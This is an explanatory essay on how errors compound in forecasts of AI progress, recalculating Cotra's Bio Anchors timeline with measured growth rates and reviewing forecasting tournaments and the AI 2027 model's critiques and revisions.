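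The record of AI's faster pace is also short, since it began in 2024 and gives forecasters less than three years of data. With three years of data, error in the estimated slope would account for half the variance of a forecast three years ahead and two thirds of the variance six years ahead. These fractions assume the pace won't change again, but it changed once within the past three years.

### Taking new bearings

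In practice, navigators check their position along the way and use the rule of 60 mainly to correct mistakes. A writer in the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator recalls a flying test in which a student might find after 20 miles that the aircraft was three miles off course. Three miles in 20 is the same as nine in 60, so the heading is wrong by about nine degrees. Turning back nine degrees stops the error growing. If the destination is another 40 miles away, turning 4.5 degrees more, or 13.5 in total, will bring the aircraft to it. A student who noticed only after 40 miles would be six miles off course with 20 to go, and would have to turn 27 degrees.

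New measurements help forecasters in the same way. Suppose the person who expects a doubling every seven months, when the truth is four, checks AI's time horizon once a year but keeps the wrong doubling time. The first forecast for the end of year four is too low by a factor of 35. A year later, starting from the new level, the forecast for the same date is too low by a factor of 14, and over the next two years the factor falls to 5.9 and then 2.4. Updating the level removes most of the error even if the forecaster never corrects the pace. But the updates come too late for anyone who has already built a power station or written a law based on the first forecast.

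An error in the slope takes longer to correct. After one year, the time horizon is 2.4 times as long as this forecaster expected. That is only slightly more than METR's usual measurement error, so the forecaster could reasonably attribute it to noise. After two years the factor is 5.9, which is too large to plausibly attribute to noise.

Very distant forecasts may get no feedback until it is too late to be useful. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that such questions take many years to resolve, so forecasters get little practice at predicting, checking and improving. One remedy is to include nearer predictions in the forecast. The *AI 2027* scenario did this, so its authors could check those predictions early in 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Such checks help only if forecasters then revise their forecasts enough, and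 their record on that is mixed.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the analogy, a single error always pushes the ship the same way. Forecasts usually contain several errors, which partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster misjudges each year's growth by half a doubling. If every mistake is in the same direction, the forecast is off by two doublings (a factor of 4) after four years and 4.5 doublings (a factor of 23) after nine. If the mistakes are independent, the typical error is one doubling (a factor of 2) after four years and 1.5 doublings (a factor of 2.8) after nine.

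The same applies to forecasts that multiply several estimates. The biological-anchors forecast, for instance, combined growth in affordable computation with improvements in algorithms, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the product may be quite accurate, but if both are too low, the errors multiply.

Adding a second forecasting method may not reduce the error much, because two methods can share a mistake. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have removed little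 of the error. AI forecasters have the same problem when many of them start from METR's chart. If the chart is misleading, they will all be misled, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about people can affect what they predict, whereas a navigator's log entries have no effect on where the port is. Dasey gives the example of a predicted market crash, which may happen simply because traders believe the prediction and sell.

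A warning can prevent what it predicts. Sempere points out that if forecasters announce a high risk, people may act to reduce it, and the forecast will then look wrong because people took it seriously. Forecasters can instead predict what would happen if nobody acted, but once people have acted, nobody can check that prediction.

Warnings about AI may also have sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by interesting people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have meant this partly as a jibe, and it is one person's opinion. But a forecast of rapid progress could plausibly attract the money and talent that make progress rapid.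 In that case, unlike an error in a ship's heading, a forecast that was too fast at first would become more accurate over time.

### A wrong heading or a wrong speed

The analogy is about direction, but most arguments over AI progress are about speed. A forecast with the wrong doubling time for AI's time horizon is wrong about speed, because AI still reaches every point the forecaster expected, only earlier or later than predicted. On a chart, the mistake looks like a ship's wrong heading because the forecast line has the wrong slope.

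Over 2,450 miles, a one-degree error in heading puts a ship about 43 miles off course. Overestimating the ship's speed by a little under 2% leaves it about as far from its expected position, but only the ship with the speed error will reach port by staying on its heading.

For AI, a wrong heading means being wrong about what kind of system will arrive. Sempere's example is that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models. They included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked for years on the dangers of advanced AI. Better estimates of the date wouldn't have helped the institute much, because it hadn't directed its work towards making that kind of system safer. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes similar mistakes about both AI and Covid, such as overlooking how social factors would affect the pandemic. It says that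 a little more effort would probably have revealed the missed features in time, but admits that this may be hindsight.

A forecaster can also get the speed of AI progress right and its direction wrong. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would complete week-long programming tasks by late 2026 would have been correct. But if they had assumed that an AI system able to do this would also have good judgment, they would have been wrong, as METR's experiment with evaluation design showed. A chart of task length can't reveal that mistake because it doesn't measure judgment.

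In his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests a way to plan for AI that depends less on judging its speed. He assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, works out what people should do, and then asks how the answer would change if the assumption were wrong. The method doesn't need an exact date, but it does need AI to remain roughly the kind of technology it is now. That assumption is safer if transformative AI is two years away than if it is twenty, because AI development would have less time to change course.

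## How did one wrong growth rate shift a major AI forecast?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast that "transformative" AI would probably arrive around 2050. Later data suggest that several of her growth rates were too low, especially the rate at which algorithms improve. In a simple calculation, correcting that rate alone moves the date from 2052 to about 2036, and correcting the others as well moves it to about 2032. Nobody knows the true date yet, so we can check only the forecast's inputs.

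### How the forecast worked

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train such a system.

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so Cotra looked to biology for guidance.

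Cotra's main estimates start from the computing power of the human brain. As Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains, a human-level system might perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) accounts for about ten FLOP per second, the system has 10¹⁵ parameters. She assumed that the training data needed grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about 250 times as much data.

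The computation needed for training also depends on how long a model must work before it gets feedback. Language models get feedback on every token, but a system that learned only from finished projects might have to work for hours between pieces of feedback. Depending on this interval, the estimates for brain-like systems ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra added estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the human genome and the computation done by all animals during evolution, and combined all the estimates into one weighted distribution.

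She then projected three trends. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. A dollar would buy twice as much computation every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount required. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own overall median was 2050.

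### Which inputs held up?

In a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared these inputs with later data. He relied on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which used measurements by Epoch AI to update a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's work.

| Growth per year | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending × computation per dollar | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
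| Length of training runs | left out | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander considers Cotra's first two trends impressively close, since she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI found had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The worst miss was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. (Alexander also writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. That seems to be a slip, because her rates multiply to about 2.4, and 3.6 is the measured growth in computation before counting algorithms.)

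The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's 1.4-fold yearly growth in spending was for the years after 2025, while the measurements mostly cover the years before. For the earlier period she expected much faster growth, with an $80 million training run by the end of 2021 and a $1 billion one by 2025. Her forecast for 2025 may even have been too high, since Crox cites an estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in February of that year. Part of her mistake about spending was expecting growth to slow in the mid-2020s. So far it hasn't, at least at Anthropic, whose spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

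### Recalculating the date

Alexander describes the distance to be crossed as twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, that means reaching about 10³⁵ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, then

years needed = 12 / log₁₀ G

With Cotra's rates, G is 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 2.37. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.374, so effective compute grows by that many orders of magnitude a year and takes 32 years to grow by twelve. That gives 2052, the same as her model's median. Changing only the last factor, from 1.3 to 3, raises G to 5.46 and its logarithm to 0.737, which cuts the time to 16 years.

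| Rates corrected | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 0.37 | 32.1 | 2052 |
| Algorithms | 5.5-fold | 0.74 | 16.3 | 2036 |
| Algorithms and length of training runs | 7.6-fold | 0.88 | 13.6 | 2034 |
| All | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's actual spending projection was less regular than this. It had spending rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output in the early 2040s, and then grow by 3% a year. By 2052 a developer could spend about $540 billion and buy 4 × 10³² FLOP. With 32 years of algorithmic progress at 30% a year, that would be equivalent to 1.7 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, a developer would reach the same total in early 2035. The shift is 17 years, compared with 16 in the simple version, so the simple version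 is a good enough approximation.

The table understates the importance of the smaller errors because it corrects them last. If we correct the other inputs before algorithms, the date moves from 2052 to 2038, and correcting algorithms then moves it only to 2032. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, algorithms account for about 55% of the total error and the other inputs for 45%. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, but that correction removes most of the error only because he counts it first.

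Cotra's forecast is a poor example of a small error growing large, because the error was large from the start. On a logarithmic scale, threefold growth is more than four times as fast as growth by a factor of 1.3, though the two rates may look close. Cotra's overall growth rate was too slow by a factor of 2.8 on that scale, and the wait was too long by the same factor, 32 years instead of 12. Only the error in effective compute compounded, reaching a factor of about 8,000 after six years.

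The corrected dates also assume that the measured rates continue. To reach the target in 2036, algorithms would have to become about 60 million times as efficient as in 2020, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. The original forecast required them to become about 4,400 times as efficient by 2052.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives a similar result. With effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, full automation of the economy moves from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which moves the date to 2030 and accounts for about half of the total shift. This cut assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. Alexander reports the 2030 date but attributes it to the new growth rates.

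### Why was algorithmic progress so badly underestimated?

Cotra had very little evidence to work from. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was from 2013, mostly before the rise of modern neural networks, and she didn't examine it in detail.

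Cotra then adjusted the estimate towards slower progress. Researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test such as image recognition, but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI or optimise for it. Such a system might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

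Halving every 16 months equals improving about 1.7-fold a year. If Cotra had used that rate unchanged, the simple calculation would have given 2045. So her adjustment added about seven years, and the gap between the image-recognition study and the later measurements added about eight more.

Alexander explains the second part by saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones. The best AI systems are always working on hard tasks. Cotra had expected a narrow test to exaggerate progress, but it understated it.

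The estimate of threefold a year is itself disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes research in which five well-known improvements to language models together saved less than a factor of 1.5 in compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a higher rate, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and matching a model is easier than advancing the frontier. If the rest of the measured growth is right, the date is 2034 if algorithms improve twofold a year and 2028 if they improve tenfold. That six-year range is much smaller than the original error.

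### What did the critics get right?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole forecast depended on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it does, developers will eventually have enough for almost any method, however wasteful. He was wrong about which assumption would matter most, since the forecast of falling prices proved one of the better ones. But the best criticism anyone made of the numbers was his passing remark that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

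Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a related flaw two years after the report. Cotra's model treated the computation required as very uncertain, spreading it over some 20 orders of magnitude, but used single values for growth in algorithms and the price of computation. A forecaster who found 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold growth all plausible would have seen medians of 2052, 2045 and 2036 respectively. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

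Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the anchors, which are estimates of the computation in a brain or in evolution, are almost useless for estimating how much an AI system needs, and that new methods would make the calculation obsolete before 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a tool for informing a forecast, to be weighed alongside other considerations.

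The choice of anchor mattered more in 2020 than Alexander suggests. He thinks the anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like system trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date. He adds that differences between the anchors matter little when the distance is twelve orders of magnitude. But the estimates for brain-like systems alone differ by seven orders of magnitude, which would take 19 years to cross at Cotra's rate. At the measured rate, it would take only seven years, so faster growth has made the choice of anchor much less important than it was in 2020.

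*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that absurd estimates don't become informative by cancelling out. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the post takes as a sign that the process for choosing anchors was disconnected from how intelligence develops. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but much less when nobody knows whether any of them measures the right thing. This objection is strong, but later data can't confirm it as they confirmed the error about algorithms, because we won't know how much computation a transformative system needs until someone trains one.

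The same post also disputes Alexander's view that no new method has overturned the forecast. It cites reasoning models, which improved AI without the usual hundredfold increase in training computation between generations. Whether this vindicates Yudkowsky depends partly on how one classifies training models to reason. Cotra's method can accommodate it as a better algorithm by raising that growth rate, but if it is a new kind of AI development, Yudkowsky was right that extrapolating from older models would miss it. Either way, he was right to think a date before 2050 was more likely than the report implied.

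### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 within two years, largely without correcting the input that turned out to be most wrong. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives several other reasons, the most important being a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured systems that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the other jobs. She also thought models might not need to learn from very long tasks, which lowered her estimate of the computation required.

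One correction was to Cotra's estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had based it on the rental cost of an older chip. A newer chip was about 2.5 times as good, large companies paid about 2.5 times less, and developers used the chips about 1.5 times as efficiently as she had assumed. Together, these differences meant her estimate was nearly ten times too low. At her original growth rate, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by less than three years.

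Cotra acknowledged that she hadn't put much thought into the trend lines, and that rising investment and AI's own contributions to research could make progress faster than they implied. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, when newer data suggested about one year. By then she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

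### Was the date chosen first?

If Cotra's inputs were independent estimates, correcting one shows what a better-informed forecast would have predicted in 2020. But perhaps they weren't independent. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that an institution can commission a long report with equations and graphs from someone sincere and still get a conclusion that doesn't shock the institution. On this view, a higher estimate for algorithms would have led to a lower one for something else, and the forecast would have stayed near 2050.

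Some of the evidence fits. Cotra based her adjustment to algorithmic progress on judgment, and it made the result less startling. Her 2022 update also shows that reasonable changes elsewhere in the model could move the date by a decade. She discussed such pressures, which pushed in both directions. Changing her mind too much might make her earlier view look unreasonable, but most of her friends expected AI to arrive soon, and she seldom heard from anyone who thought her dates were too early.

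However, if Cotra had accepted a threefold rate, it would have been very hard to keep the date at 2052 by adjusting other inputs. Algorithms improving at that rate would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 25 years, even if developers never used more computation than they had in 2020. To keep the date, she would have had to assume that the computation used for training would shrink by a fifth every year, or raise the requirement from 10³⁵ FLOP to almost 10⁴⁷, well above even the estimate for evolution.

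The 2050 forecast was not especially safe either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to predict several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that putting their median answers into Cotra's model gave a date of around 2090. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, and they predicted a $35 million run for 2024, a figure already exceeded by 2023. The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

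Social pressure could therefore plausibly explain some of the seven years that Cotra's adjustment added, but it is a poor explanation for the other eight or so years, which came from the only suitable study she had.

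## Do forecasters correct their errors or carry them forward?

Nobody can yet check Cotra's date for transformative AI, but many shorter-term forecasts have reached their dates. In 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Around the start of 2025, a different group predicted the next year's scores fairly well but expected only about half the actual revenue. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. It corrects its errors, though often in several steps, and its latest correction relies heavily on one report.

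### What forecasters expected in 2022

The low spending estimates that Hadshar put into Cotra's model came from superforecasters in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists taking part. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

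The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that later happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last result is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

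| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the forecasters probably made one large error, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four misses. However closely the results are linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'.

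Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. Taking a median doesn't remove errors that forecasters share.

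We also can't tell from the record whose distant forecasts to trust, because people who did well on the short-range questions held much the same range of views about long-term risks as those who did badly.

### What forecasters expected for 2025

The AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

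| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
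| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and their errors weren't all in the same direction. Forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, some had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some had reasoned that scores climb quickly in the middle of a test's range and would soon approach the top.

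We can't conclude from the survey that forecasters had learned from 2022, because its respondents were mostly different people looking one year ahead instead of nearly three. They had also come to the survey through a publication about AI, which probably attracts people who expect fast progress. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a clearer case of learning. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to 2050.

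The survey's forecasters overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue by nearly half. The revenue error doesn't fit what the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested, which is that models become impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If he is right, the forecasters should have overestimated AI's effects.

The revenue miss combined two smaller errors. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was already about $6.4 billion, so the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.4. The median forecast also underestimated growth by a factor of 1.4, since it implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure and revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one. Multiplied together, the two errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

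Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate and says many respondents doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. But events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this miss is much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the one about revenue.

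### The curve behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which, during 2027, AI takes over programming at a leading company and becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance and each of many later years a smaller one, and still think a date after 2027 more likely than not. *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

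The date drew on a model from *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Such a system could do any programming the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes at 80% success, assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon required was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, mostly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than a company's real ones. For real tasks, he would have required six months.

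The model then allows for three shapes of growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. In the shrinking case, with a first doubling time of T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. As n grows, this approaches 10T and never exceeds it. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

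In a June 2025 critique, the writer titotal objected that this limit doesn't depend on where AI starts. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement from different starting points. It leaves out other parts of the model, such as the time needed to make the system cheaper and the help AI gives researchers.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
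|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Under steady growth, starting at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes delays the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by more than two years. On the shrinking curve, the delay is four months, and even a system that could do nothing would become a superhuman coder in under four years. A model meant to estimate how far AI still has to go should depend more on where AI is now.

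Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because in their view the doubling time depends on how capable AI is. If doublings take 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each is a tenth shorter than the last, they must have taken about 8.4 months at 15 seconds. Starting there would add 39 months instead of four.

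This answers the objection about the starting level, but the date still depends on two other numbers that nobody knew well. One is the first doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic thought could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months. That range alone puts the point where the horizon becomes infinite anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. The other is how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which they fixed at 10% without a range. At 5%, reaching Lifland's requirement would take 51 months, and at 15% it would take 28.

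### Must the curve bend?

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main argument for a shrinking doubling time is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They and others also think very long tasks require few new skills, since planning and noticing mistakes matter in all of them.

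A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the bend has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI system that can check its own software can keep finding and fixing mistakes for as long as the task lasts. This is the most convincing case, but it covers only tasks of this kind.

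A forecast for 2027 depends on when the general trend should bend, which none of these arguments determines. Lifland guessed that the effect would become substantial for tasks of weeks to months. When he estimated how hard successive doublings should be, he found the model's formula too aggressive at short task lengths, where it was making its predictions. He and Kokotajlo still concluded that they should have given the shrinking curve more than 45%. For their next model, they kept the formula but reduced the shrinkage to about 8% per doubling.

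The modellers did accept other corrections. Their model assumed that AI would gradually speed up AI research, from 1.1 times the normal pace to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the speed-up to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but a coding mistake made it 3.06. Fixing this moved the median date by nine months. This fix, the other changes that critics prompted and a few of the modellers' own together moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

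titotal thought the model too weak for people to base life decisions on. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the alternative was intuition alone, which is worse. They also paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The coding mistake supports both sides. Its effect on the date was as large as many of the disagreements people were having about AI, and the model's apparent precision hid it. But outsiders could find it only because the code was public, and nobody can debug an intuition.

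### Later, then earlier again

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its members' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
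| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported a bigger change than this because they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Still, the time Kokotajlo expected it would take to reach AGI roughly doubled, from about two and a half years in January 2025 to about five a year later.

Results from 2025 gave some reason for the move. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's predictions for August with actual results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on a revised version of OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified. The post called the predictions remarkably accurate because AI was only about a month late.

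Commenters replied that a month's delay is a lot when the forecast was only four or five months old. If progress stayed 25% behind, the events forecast for January 2027 would slip to June, and if it stayed 33% behind, they would slip to August. The delay would keep growing because the error is in the rate of progress. One reader put the shortfall on OSWorld as high as 46%, partly because the revised test seemed easier.

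Someone in the same discussion suggested that a delay could compound, because if AI that helps with research arrives late, so does everything it would have helped invent. The scenario didn't have AI speeding up research much until 2026, so this couldn't have affected the 2025 results, but it would matter later if the scenario's feedback loop were real.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put the takeoff from August 2027 to December 2028.

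Their own dates had already started moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised task set showed faster growth and new models had kept up the faster trend. He also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The second change rests on judgment rather than a new measurement, but it also brings the date forward.

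In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the forecast dates slightly earlier and said they felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had become less satisfied with the time horizon as a measure, because nobody knows how long a horizon would correspond to an automated coder. So they added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Less than three months later, they moved their forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would do better to rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance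 that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Correction or overreaction?

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up came about five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted, although most of the scenario's other measurable predictions were still running late. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

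How much such a surprise should change a forecast depends on how easily the evidence could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress this much, and an 80% chance that a study would report the speedup if it had happened. If a study would report the speedup 1% of the time when it hadn't happened, a forecaster who sees such a report should raise the 4% to 77%. If the rate of false reports is 5%, the forecaster should raise it to 40%, and if the rate is 20%, to 14%.

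METR put the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and guessed at AI's share. The forecasters' main model nonetheless kept only simulated futures in which the speed-up was about 1.7, in effect treating METR's central estimate as a fact. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining futures than in most of those that met the first condition.

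The surviving futures are also odd in how good AI's research judgment is. In the typical one, it already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important work on its own, and OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, it may just have been unlikely, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusion.

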